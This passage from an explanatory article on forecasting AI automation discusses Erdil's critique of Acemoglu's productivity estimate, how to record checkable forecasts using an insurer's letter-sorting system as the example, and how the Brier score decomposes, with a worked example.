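The rule also can't allow for a factor that the forecaster wrongly treats as fixed. Erdil discusses a forecast by the economist Daron Acemoglu, who multiplied the share of work exposed to language models (20%) by the share of exposed work worth automating (23%) and by the productivity gain on that work (about 18%). This gives a productivity increase of around 0.8% over ten years. Erdil thinks this is reasonable for slightly better versions of existing models, but he objects that the 20% describes what AI could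 do at the time. He expects that share to grow a great deal within the decade. A range built around 20% would have to be very wide to include that possibility.

### Recording the forecast

An estimate is easier to learn from if the insurer writes it down so that someone else could mark it right or wrong. Nobody could mark "AI will probably handle most of the post soon" wrong. A better version specifies the measure, the date, the threshold and the judges: "There is an 80% chance that in December 2027 the system will misroute fewer than 5% of 1,000 letters drawn at random, with three clerks setting the right answers."

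The probability should reflect more than the trial. With the simple Bayesian method that Bowyer and colleagues recommend, six errors in 200 letters imply an 88% chance that the true error rate is below 5%. But the letters will change before December 2027, and the prompt may work less well on the new ones, so 80% is more sensible. The insurer should also record its reasoning, because a forecast can come true for reasons the forecaster never considered.

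A forecast is more informative when it gives two points on the probability curve instead of one. Erdil put his median for the full automation of remote work at about 20 years and gave it a 30% chance of happening within ten. Someone else with the same median might have said 5% or 45%, and would plan very differently for the next decade. Erdil's forecast would still be hard to score without a definition of "full automation". Graders had the same difficulty with the surveys of AI researchers.

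A common way to score such forecasts is the Brier score, the average of (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Bhattacharyya and colleagues use a standard way of dividing the score, which works as well for people's forecasts as for models' ratings:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + *b*(1 − *b*).

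Calibration error is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that don't. The overall share of events that happened is *b*.

Suppose a project manager makes 20 forecasts. She gives ten of the events an 80% chance, and six of them happen. She gives the other ten a 30% chance, and three happen. Her calibration error is 0.02, her resolution is 0.0225 and *b*(1 − *b*) is 0.2475, so her score is 0.245, barely better than the 0.2475 she would have scored by answering 45% every time. Her forecasts separated more likely events from less likely ones, but overconfidence in the first group cancelled nearly all the benefit. If she had said 60% instead of 80%, her score would have been 0.225.

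One forecast can't reveal this kind of error, and an insurer may automate only one post room. But it can forecast each part of the project separately, such as the error rate on handwritten letters, the accuracy on queue 17B, the weeks needed to connect the scanners and the hours clerks spend checking in the first month. It should also forecast success in the trial separately from success in ordinary use. If the model passes the trial but the clerks are still sorting most of the post a year later, the insurer will know that it judged the model correctly but underestimated the work of putting it into use.
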